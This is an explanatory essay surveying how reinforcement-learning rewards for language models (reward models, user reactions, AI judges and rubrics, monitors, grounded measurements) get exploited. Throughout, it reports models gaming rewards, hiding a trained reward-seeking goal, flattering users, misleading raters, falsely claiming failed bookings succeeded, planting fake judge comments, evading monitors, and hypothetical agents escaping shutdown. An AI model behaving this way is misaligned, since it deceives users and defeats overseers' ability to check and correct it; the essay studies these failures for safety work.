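A reward model learns from a limited set of choices and may pick up features, such as length, that merely tend to accompany good answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier case in which a reward model trained on StackExchange votes led a policy to write longer but worse answers.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a "Love" reaction (a heart emoji), which about 0.1% of replies do. They had reasons to trust this signal. New users who gave more Love reactions on their first day were more likely to still be active in their second week. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score also had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual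 rate of Love reactions. But nobody had trained those ten versions to earn Love reactions, so the correlation was not evidence of what a policy would do once it was rewarded for them.

The team then trained three versions with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on the heart reward, alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on real users. Hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and 28% at 0.3, while the helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%. The version with the highest weight also started saying goodbye for no reason. Users often send a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said it turn after turn.

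However, the goodbyes can't explain much of the gain. If each extra goodbye had double the usual chance of getting a heart, they would account for about 2 points of the 28 percent gain. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone, which users may well have liked. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

In the Meta experiment, the policy found a quirk by trial and error. A policy might also exploit quirks that it has read about. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic built a model that did this and hid it, and asked four teams to investigate what was wrong with the model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Anthropic's model from Llama 3.3 70B, which has public weights.

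The team first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 biases in reward models. According to the documents, for example, reward models score any recipe higher if it includes chocolate and score health answers lower if they encourage the user to see a doctor. The team then sampled several answers to each prompt and had an AI classifier score each answer by how many of the listed biases it exploited. Further training pushed the model toward the two highest-scoring answers and away from the two lowest. Of the 51 biases involved at this stage, the team kept five out of the training data.

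The model also came to exploit those five more often. It had apparently learned something closer to "do whatever reward models score highly" than a list of 46 habits, which would make it reward-seeking. Another test supported this more weakly. When a news article in the prompt described a new bias, the model exploited it only slightly more if the article attributed the preference to reward models rather than to, say, an academic reviewer. In Anthropic's original, this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training.

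A final round of training taught the model not to reveal any of this. Before that round, an AI interrogator could often get the model to mention reward-model biases, but afterwards the rate was close to zero over 100 conversations. Examining the model's internals was more promising. The same internal feature was active whether the model was adding a film recommendation, writing a needless decimal point or urging the user to vote.

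Sheshadri and colleagues instilled this behavior deliberately, and the score was a count of items on a list rather than the output of a working reward model. Their result is weak evidence about how often ordinary training would produce a model that behaves this way, but it suggests that developers could miss one if they only talked to it.

### When people prefer the wrong answer

A perfect model of human preferences would still reward bad answers if people preferred them. The best-known case is sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are false. Shapira and colleagues attribute it more to the preferences than to a fault in the reward model. A rater may choose the agreeable answer because it seems kinder, or because they share the misconception. An earlier analysis that Shapira and colleagues cite found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's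 beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions and added a hint that the user believed something false, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". They then generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

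They also had a model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers, which optimizes harder for the reward, made the model more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement but less sycophantic on the rest, which were the majority. The experiment doesn't show where the bias came from, since a reward model might also score a correction too low because it doesn't know the right answer.

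One remedy is to subtract a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the 60–40 example above, if the 60% is a preference for agreement, the penalty is 0.41, equal to the reward gap. Agreement is hard to detect, though, because an answer can endorse a belief by what it leaves out. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may also learn to exploit its errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats shifts in the rater's state as a separate source of bias that a reward model can learn and training can amplify.

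Raters who want the correct answer can also fail to recognize it. Wen and colleagues tested this with two kinds of task. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with ordinary methods and paid people to judge their outputs before and after training. Thirty-five people judged the reading task, with three minutes per question. Ten programming students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

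For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and the other on people's verdicts on arguments like these. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters' habits by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward agreed with the raters almost as well as they agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

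| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chat preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With two answers to choose from, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. The judges were still making an effort. Those checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

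The trained models had become better at appearing correct. On the reading task, they invented statistics or quoted selectively from the passage, and they stopped contradicting themselves mid-argument. Their wrong programs were harder to read, so the students relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs passed. As a check, the team also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward probably caused the misleading behaviour.

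These models were small by today's standards, and the judges worked under time pressure with no help, but there is a mechanism behind the basic finding. Nobody intended to train a model to mislead people, but a policy that can't get more answers right can still raise its score by making the wrong ones more convincing.

### Training on live reactions

Williams and colleagues studied what might happen if developers trained models on the reactions of users instead of raters. For ethical and practical reasons, they simulated the users with language models. In one setting, a user tempted by something harmful, such as drug use, asked a chatbot therapist for advice. In another, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error.

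The chatbot behaved well at first in both settings. After a few rounds of training, it encouraged harmful behavior in the therapy setting and claimed that failed bookings had gone through in the booking setting. The team then made only 2% of the therapy users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify those users from hints about their character and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity could not distinguish this model from the original.

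The safeguards tested were unreliable. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Filtering out bad conversations with an AI judge often helped, but in the booking task it led the chatbot to stop lying and instead talk users out of the trip, which was harder to spot.

The simulated users were cruder than real ones, and the researchers call one of their four settings unrealistic. The Meta experiment, with real people, found exclamation marks and goodbyes, which are much less harmful than encouraging drug use. But Han and colleagues mostly examined the overall tone and sample conversations, so they could easily have missed harm aimed at 2% of users.

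The most prominent real case was an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27 OpenAI could see a problem, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

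The GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company had tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Both explanations are OpenAI's early assessment. Because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, nobody outside the company can say how much the user-feedback reward contributed.

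OpenAI's checks before release failed for a related reason. The company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in the reward, so a model that had learned to please users would pass. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because users liked it. It has since promised to block releases over such problems, even when user trials look good.

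*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor trained its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions and released a new version as often as every five hours. In a trial with Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

The method's proponents make the best argument for using live users as a reward source. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will complain if it doesn't work, so each attempted hack in effect gets reported as a bug. The proponents add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

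Cursor gives two examples of reward hacking by Composer. Cursor had been discarding any example in which the agent made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make one on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. This is close to reward tampering, since the agent was in effect choosing which of its failures counted. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures and the second by changing the reward.

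Both tricks exploited the rules that turned reactions into a score, rather than fooling users. Cursor's monitoring caught the excess of questions, and Cursor mentioned no complaints. But models can also fool users. An edit may survive because it is good or because nobody noticed its flaws, and the programming students in Wen's study approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs.

### Would better-informed raters be enough?

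Ajeya Cotra made the general case against human feedback in 2022, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. People make systematic errors when they judge a model's work, so a deceptive answer will sometimes earn a higher reward than an honest one. A model that understands how its developers train it can work out when this will happen, and training will reinforce it for acting on that knowledge. The model's best strategy is then to appear safe and helpful at all times and to deceive people when that earns more reward, which Cotra calls "playing the training game".

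Cotra also argues that AI systems trained this way would more likely than not take over from humanity. This conclusion assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that the method keeps working as models grow, and that developers take only basic precautions. The narrower claim that human feedback rewards the appearance of good work doesn't depend on these assumptions, but it does require raters to make predictable mistakes, which Wen and colleagues found they do. Deliberate deception also requires a model that reasons about its grader. Cotra thought the models of 2022 couldn't do this, but the version of OpenAI's o3 that tailored its code to grader.py later did.

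Using better raters might help, and Wen's study offers some support for this. The "correct" answers in the reading task also came from people, with three to five readers per question working without a time limit. Much of the gap the study measured was therefore between hurried and careful judgement, and developers can pay for more careful judgement. However, one of the reward models was trained on data from people who also had no time limit, and the policy trained on it still became much more misleading.

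In the essay's *Appendices* on the Cold Takes blog, Cotra considers having well-informed people grade how a model talks to less informed ones, so that telling flat-earthers what they want to hear earns no reward. She agrees that this would probably stop some kinds of deception, but argues that a capable model could behave as if the best-informed group the developers can afford to hire were always watching. She suggests that even if the medieval Catholic Church had trained a model with its best scholars as raters, complete honesty would not have earned the most reward.

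Another proposal is to make the model justify its answers. Cotra expects this to work well in mathematics and physics, where a proof or demonstration can settle a question with little effort. In economics or policy, the argument people find most persuasive is often not the correct one. Debate between models might help by breaking a hard question into parts that anyone can judge. But the only systematic study she knew of, which used human debaters, found that dishonest debaters often had a way to win.

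Researchers have also given raters AI assistants that criticize an answer, write test cases or split up the task. Wen and colleagues reviewed this work in 2024 and found that most of it had not been tested on subtle, misleading errors. This is the most important test, because a critic that catches ordinary mistakes may still miss the ones that a policy has learned to hide. Other developers have replaced the human raters with an AI model.

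## AI judges applying written criteria

A language model used as a judge receives the prompt, the output and written criteria, and its verdict becomes the reward. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

An AI judge can read a whole episode, including every command an agent ran, and score work that no program can check, such as medical advice. Unlike a reward model, which outputs only a number, it can also give reasons, so a developer who disagrees with a verdict can see which criterion caused it and rewrite that criterion. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, adds that developers don't have to engineer a new reward function for every task. Judges should also improve as language models do, and the study calls it natural for developers to use each generation of models to judge the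 next.

There is good evidence that rewards from an AI judge applying written criteria can work. Dash and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions with explicit requirements, such as a length limit or a banned word. An AI judge supplied the reward by checking each answer against a list of requirements, and the trained model was then tested with programs that check such requirements exactly. Its score on IFEval, a standard test of this skill, rose from 73.9% to 85.0%. When exact programs supplied the reward instead, the score reached 88.9%, so the AI judge produced most of the gain that exact programs did. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, notes that written criteria can also supplement an answer check, as they did against miracle steps.

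### From a constitution to a rubric

Anthropic's Constitutional AI method (2022) used one list of general principles, the "constitution", for all prompts. An AI model picked which of two answers better followed the principles, and these choices replaced human comparisons in training a reward model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., Scale AI, 2026) describes a later move toward rubrics written for each prompt.

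Language models often write these rubrics too. The instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) ask for four categories of criteria: Essential for critical facts and safety checks, Important for key reasoning, Optional for style or extra depth, and Pitfall for common mistakes. In the version that Mahmoud and colleagues use, the judge decides whether each criterion holds, and the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

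where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. A negative weight marks a fault, and an answer earns those points by avoiding it.

Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. It generally isn't, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. A rubric might have four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Short, correct answer | Long, wrong answer |
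|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against the combination because of bleeding | 5 | Yes | No |
| Lists signs of bleeding to watch for | 3 | No | Yes |
| Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist | 2 | No | Yes |
| Uses clear headings | 1 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **5/11 ≈ 0.45** | **6/11 ≈ 0.55** |

The long answer includes the wrong advice that an occasional ibuprofen is fine, but it still scores higher because it meets the three easy criteria. If GRPO compared only these two answers, the wrong one would get an advantage of +1 and the correct one −1, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small gap between their scores.

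This rubric works when the model knows about the interaction, because it can then meet all four criteria and score 1. A model that doesn't know can only score points on the easy criteria. The developer could add a fifth criterion, "says the combination is safe", with a weight of −5. The short answer would then earn 10/16, or about 0.63, and the long one 6/16, or about 0.38. But someone has to foresee the mistake, and it's easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer can go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues classified the rubric items for 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight was on items that reward an answer for containing something. None of the criteria in their training data had a negative weight.

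Judging each criterion separately is easier for an AI judge than giving one overall verdict. When Dash and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, for a single verdict on each answer, it accepted only 55% of the answers that met every requirement. When it judged one requirement at a time, it correctly passed 86% of the requirements that were met. With both methods, it wrongly passed about 29% of the answers or requirements that should have failed.

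### Judges that reason and critics that attack

A judge may do better if it works through the problem before giving a score. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter judge at Meta to do this, rewarding it when its verdict on a 1.7-billion-parameter model's answer matched a stronger model's verdict. They then used the judge to train the small model on mathematics problems whose answers are hard to verify with a rule-based program. The small model averaged 43.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.0% after training with an ordinary reward model.

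That reward model had only 8 billion parameters, so the judge's size may explain part of the difference. Whitehouse and colleagues also found that the judge had to be considerably more capable than the policy and trained on the policy's own answers. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use as its judge.

Another approach is to look for the worst fault instead of checking a full list. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write biographies and another, the critic, to pick out a claim that was likely to be false. An outside validator checked that claim against Wikipedia. The critic earned one point if the claim was false, and otherwise the writer did. With an 8-billion-parameter writer, the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies rose from 65% to 89%. Checking every claim during training gave 87% and took more than five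 times as many checks.

The critic has to keep learning. When Wu and colleagues froze it, the writer raised its accuracy partly by stating fewer facts. In a similar experiment with code, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, as the policy learned to avoid the critic's usual tests. The validator matters even more. When random verdicts replaced it, the trained model's biographies were slightly less accurate than the untrained model's. So the method suits tasks where someone can check a single claim reliably but checking every claim is impractical.

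### Winning over the judge

A language model judge reads the whole answer, not just the boxed number, so anything in the answer can affect its verdict. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can easily exploit language models that judge mathematics without special training.

Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They held back the correct answers to measure accuracy. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The policy had learned to write authoritatively, to declare problems flawed and to insert comments written as if they came from the judge. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000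 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Their remedy was debate, in which the policy also played a critic that argued against each solution before the judge decided. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's. Accuracy peaked at 74.8% and held up as training continued, compared with 77.3% from training on the correct answers. But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Against a deliberately weakened judge, the critic still bluffed and made up quotations. These results are all from mathematics, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to detect on subjective questions.

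Judges can also have simpler biases toward an answer's form. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such biases. One judge scored each answer normally, and another added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. A 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. In the runs on instruction following, this took about 116 steps for the favored words and 478 for self-praise. The policy generally found a feature sooner when that feature tended to accompany good answers early in training.

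On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, ordinary training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

A weakness in a judge can lead to gaming only if the policy produces answers that exploit it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), 19 of 174,760 answers from one untrained policy fell into any of 14 families of known exploits.

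### Criteria met in word only

A judge that isn't swayed by tone may still apply its criteria too loosely. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they measured how much of the policy's credit on newly satisfied criteria was unanimously rejected by a panel of three frontier models. On medical questions, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% over training with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. In about a third of these errors, the judge gave credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

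The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. A better judge therefore makes each kind of mistake less often without eliminating any of them.

A strong judge also can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. After medical training with the strong judge, the frontier panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. It rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The answers had grown longer and contained more false claims, which fits a rubric that mostly rewards including things. The panel's AI models may have their own biases, but the same models reversed their preference without the rubrics.

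*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, argues that a fixed rubric gives the policy a stable target. For example, a model that opens every answer with a tidy summary can satisfy a "well-organized" criterion whatever the content. In the paper's medical run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the score given by the training judge on separate test questions rose to 72%. The score given by a stronger judge on the same answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined.

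Researchers tried dropout, which removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step so that no single shortcut raises the reward every time. With 50% removed, the stronger judge's average score over the last 200 steps was 30.1% on medicine and 57.4% on science, compared with 28.2% and 50.4% for the full rubric. Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points for the full rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faults in the rubric before training starts, which developers could combine with dropout.

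Developers who can use only a weak judge also need to know when to stop training, and they can't rely on the judge's own score. In the weak-judge runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, that score kept rising after the panel's score had peaked. They suggest a test that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

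### Mistakes that judges share

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) found that judges from different companies often make the same mistakes. The researchers trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. With a lenient judge, the models learned to answer every question, so the researchers also tried stricter judges.

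Before training, Llama 3.1 8B knew 187 capitals of countries that no longer exist, not counting any in the training questions. After training under the strictest setting for one judge, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them, including the capital of the Roman Empire. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused, so it had not forgotten most of them.

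The refusals came from a few of the judge's verdicts. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that the model answered correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. In another run, with a more lenient grader, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on these 12 answers. The model refused 5% of the questions about unseen capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them.

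The model was avoiding answers that the judge did tend to reject, so this wasn't gaming. But it helps explain which of a judge's errors matter most. When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the policy mostly memorized it for that one question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. A judge's doubt about a whole category spread to the rest of that category. Preferences for form also spread, and a grader that rewarded long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs.

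Using several judges did not solve the problem. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the others also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. Training on a strict majority vote of five judges still led the two models to refuse questions about 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

When a model judges its own answers, the judge has all the same blind spots as the writer. Dash and colleagues tested this by using one set of parameters both to write answers and to check them against the list of criteria. The model could then raise its reward by writing better answers or by judging more leniently. Over 400 steps, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% while the reward it gave itself rose, which they call "always-yes collapse".

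To prevent this, they trained the model to judge using examples with known labels and its own recent answers, took several votes on each item, and penalized it for approving items in failed answers. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a small improvement on the starting model but well short of the 84.0% reached in 200 steps with a separate GPT-OSS-120B judge.

Yue and Vance found that a simpler kind of self-judging held up better. They rewarded the model for giving the answer that most of its samples had agreed on before training. Those samples were fixed, so the model could not make its grader more lenient. On new questions, this worked about as well on average as training with the answer key, although the models still refused to answer roughly one in ten questions about former capitals they knew.

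### Monitors that subtract reward

A judge can also look for cheating, in which case it's called a monitor. The grader subtracts a penalty from the reward of any episode the monitor flags. This makes the monitor part of the reward source, so the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes too. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that penalizing the gaming a monitor detects can leave undetected gaming in place.

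In a toy example from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a very small model answers simple questions, such as what color a banana is, and earns an unintended bonus for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". A monitor catches the first three words but misses "indeed". When flagged answers are penalized, the model learns to use "indeed", for example by writing that a banana is indeed yellow.

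The same pattern appeared in an 8-billion-parameter model that solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code. The puzzles allowed three kinds of cheating, and the monitor detected only one. Without a countermeasure, the model learned to cheat in most episodes. With a penalty, it stopped using the detectable kind entirely, so the monitor found no cheating. But it still cheated in another way in about 26% of episodes.

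Their alternative, GRAFT, does not change the reward and instead uses the monitor to decide which part of the model learns from each episode. The researchers freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons, called "retain" and "forget". Episodes that the monitor flags update only the forget set, and all other episodes update both. After training, the researchers delete the forget set, which ideally removes the cheating too. Because a flag never lowers the reward, the policy gets no extra reward for evading the monitor. The researchers also train the retain set without the forget set, usually on separate tasks where cheating is impossible, so that the model still works after the deletion.

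On the arithmetic puzzles, the full model cheated in up to 38% of episodes, always in the detectable way. Deleting the forget set brought cheating of every kind close to zero. On a version of the puzzles that didn't allow cheating, the remaining model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. The undetectable cheats never became common, probably because the detectable one already earned the full reward. When the researchers ignored the monitor and updated both sets on every episode, cheating stayed at about 22% after the deletion. Inoculation prompting, which adds a prompt that encourages the bad behavior during training and removes it afterwards, reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it.

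Ward and colleagues also adapted GRAFT to a 32-billion-parameter model, which learned by imitating transcripts of coding agents. Half of the transcripts involved cheating, but only a fifth of the cheating ones were labeled. When explicitly told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the resulting model never did, while a model trained only on honest transcripts cheated on about 30% of them. Without that instruction, most of the methods they compared produced little cheating, so GRAFT had no clear advantage. They ran each method only once and didn't use reinforcement learning.

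The reinforcement learning results cover only models of up to 8 billion parameters that gave one answer per task. The monitors were simple rules with deliberate blind spots, and a language model used as a monitor may make less predictable mistakes. The researchers picked tasks where penalties fail, so the results don't show how often that happens in ordinary training.

GRAFT often reduced performance on the intended task somewhat, possibly because useful skills were in the neurons that the researchers deleted. On two of six toy tasks, performance fell almost to zero when they skipped training the retain set separately. Cheating can also remain if what the forget set learns from detected cheats doesn't carry over to the ones the monitor misses.

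## Measurements taken from the world

Human raters and AI judges usually score an output before anyone has acted on it. A doctor who rates a model's exercise plan is predicting whether the plan will work. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (David Silver and Richard Sutton, 2025) proposes carrying out such plans and measuring what happens.

Silver and Sutton argue that scoring answers by predicting how well they will work, which they call "human prejudgement", limits how good a model can get, because training can't reinforce a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate. People can often recognize a good answer that they couldn't have written, so the limit is higher than the raters' own ability. But a treatment that works would still get a low score if it looked wrong to every doctor. In Silver and Sutton's historical example, an agent trained on expert answers from 1,000 years ago might have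 explained physical events in theistic terms, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago might have explained them in Newtonian terms. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton argue that an agent needs to do the same.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes grounded rewards, which are scores taken from the consequences of an action. A health assistant could be rewarded based on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, a language tutor on exam results, and a climate agent on carbon dioxide levels. Other possible signals include profit, crop yields, energy use and likes. People can also supply grounded rewards, as long as they report what happened to them. For example, someone who eats a cake can report whether it was tasty, whereas an expert who rates only the recipe is prejudging it.

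The best evidence for Silver and Sutton's argument comes from games and mathematics. AlphaZero discovered new strategies in chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand human-written proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. But in these cases a program could score the result exactly, and they acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind never extended to open-ended problems with "seemingly ill-defined rewards". These results therefore support their claim about the ceiling more than they support using heart rate or exam results as rewards.

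Investors have put large sums into the idea. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026). Sequoia Capital, an investor, says in its announcement, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, that the company trains its agents with no human data. Sutton has started a lab to build an AI that learns in real time (Constantin, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, 2026).

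### A reward that the user can adjust

An agent that only maximizes sleep is no help to someone learning Spanish. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a reward function that changes with the user's goal. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and output a single number as the reward. They give no formula, but the simplest version would be a weighted sum of measurements:

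$$R = w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + \dots + w_n m_n$$

Each m is a measurement, such as steps walked or an exam mark, and each w is a weight that the network sets. If the user asks to get fitter, the network puts weight on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user asks to learn Spanish, it puts the weight on exam results.

Learning then happens at two levels. At the lower level, the agent learns to raise R, using measurements that arrive automatically all day. At the upper level, the user occasionally says how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network, so a little human feedback can direct a lot of automatic learning. Suppose the agent gets so much reward for steps that it keeps sending a user with a sore knee out for walks. When the user complains, the weight on steps falls and reported pain starts to lower R.

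Silver and Sutton present an adjustable reward as a safety benefit. Their example is the thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole planet into paperclips. They argue that signs of human concern would change the goal long before that point, much as people revise the targets they set for each other when they notice someone gaming them. They also expect an agent that learns from experience to adapt when equipment breaks or society changes, and to notice when it is upsetting people.

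They don't claim to have solved the problem, and write that, as with goals that people set for each other, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". Agents that act alone for long periods also give people fewer chances to step in, and agents that don't learn from human data may be harder to understand.

### The step tracker on the paint shaker

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give reinforcement learning agents safe goals, replied within weeks in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that the most powerful future AI will probably learn this way, but he doesn't think the two-level scheme would make it safe.

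An agent rewarded for improving measurements of a user's health or skills can do so in dishonest or harmful ways. If the reward counts steps registered on a wearable tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward includes hours of sleep, the agent can drug the user. An agent rewarded for a Spanish exam result could bribe or threaten the examiner. Even if fitness is measured accurately, an agent could raise it by forcing the user to exercise all day.

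User feedback can also be gamed. If satisfaction counts toward the reward, the agent can gain by pressuring users to say they are satisfied, or by changing them so that they show fewer signs of distress. Choosing among many signals doesn't help either. Byrnes imagines a system that sets the weights on 100 different measurements and calls it "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If a powerful agent would do something dangerous under every possible setting of the weights, no method of choosing between settings removes the danger.

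Developers normally deal with gaming by training an agent, looking at what it does and fixing the reward. This would work for the CoastRunners boat, since the designers could reward it for passing points along the course or remove the targets. Byrnes expects the method to keep working for some time, but it fails once an agent can anticipate the fix and plan around it. An agent that expects its developers to shut it down or edit its goals can copy itself elsewhere, or hide what it is doing so that they see nothing to fix.

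He adds that an agent can go wrong even if the reward is right. Agents of this kind choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, and that estimate can be wrong in new situations. An agent that overestimates a plan usually tries it, gets less reward than expected and corrects the estimate. The correction comes too late if the plan was to escape or to rewrite the reward function.

Milder versions of the first two problems have already appeared in Meta's experiment with heart reactions, which resemble the likes on Silver and Sutton's list, and in the chatbot that lied to simulated users about failed bookings. Neither model threatened anyone. These experiments don't test the claim that agents will plan around their developers' fixes, which concerns much more capable systems.

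### How far the objection reaches

Byrnes claims that nobody has yet found a safe reward function. He thinks one probably exists, since human brains also learn from rewards and some people are both very capable and kind.

He also makes a partial exception for language models. A model that first learns to predict human writing picks up human habits, including decency, before it receives any reward. If it seems kind, he takes that as some evidence that it is. An agent trained from nothing on measurements would start without those habits, so its kindness might only be a way to earn reward. The objection therefore applies most directly to agents like the ones Sequoia says Ineffable is building, and less to a language model that gets a grounded reward late in training.

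The exception weakens as more of a model's behavior comes from reinforcement learning. Byrnes wrote in April 2025 that this share was small but growing, and that bad behavior was growing with it. The longer training runs Karpathy described at the end of that year have probably increased the share since. Commenting on his own post, Byrnes called the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 a minor training problem that companies would soon correct without new ideas. Cursor's repairs to Composer's reward fit the point that developers can still fix gaming when they see it.

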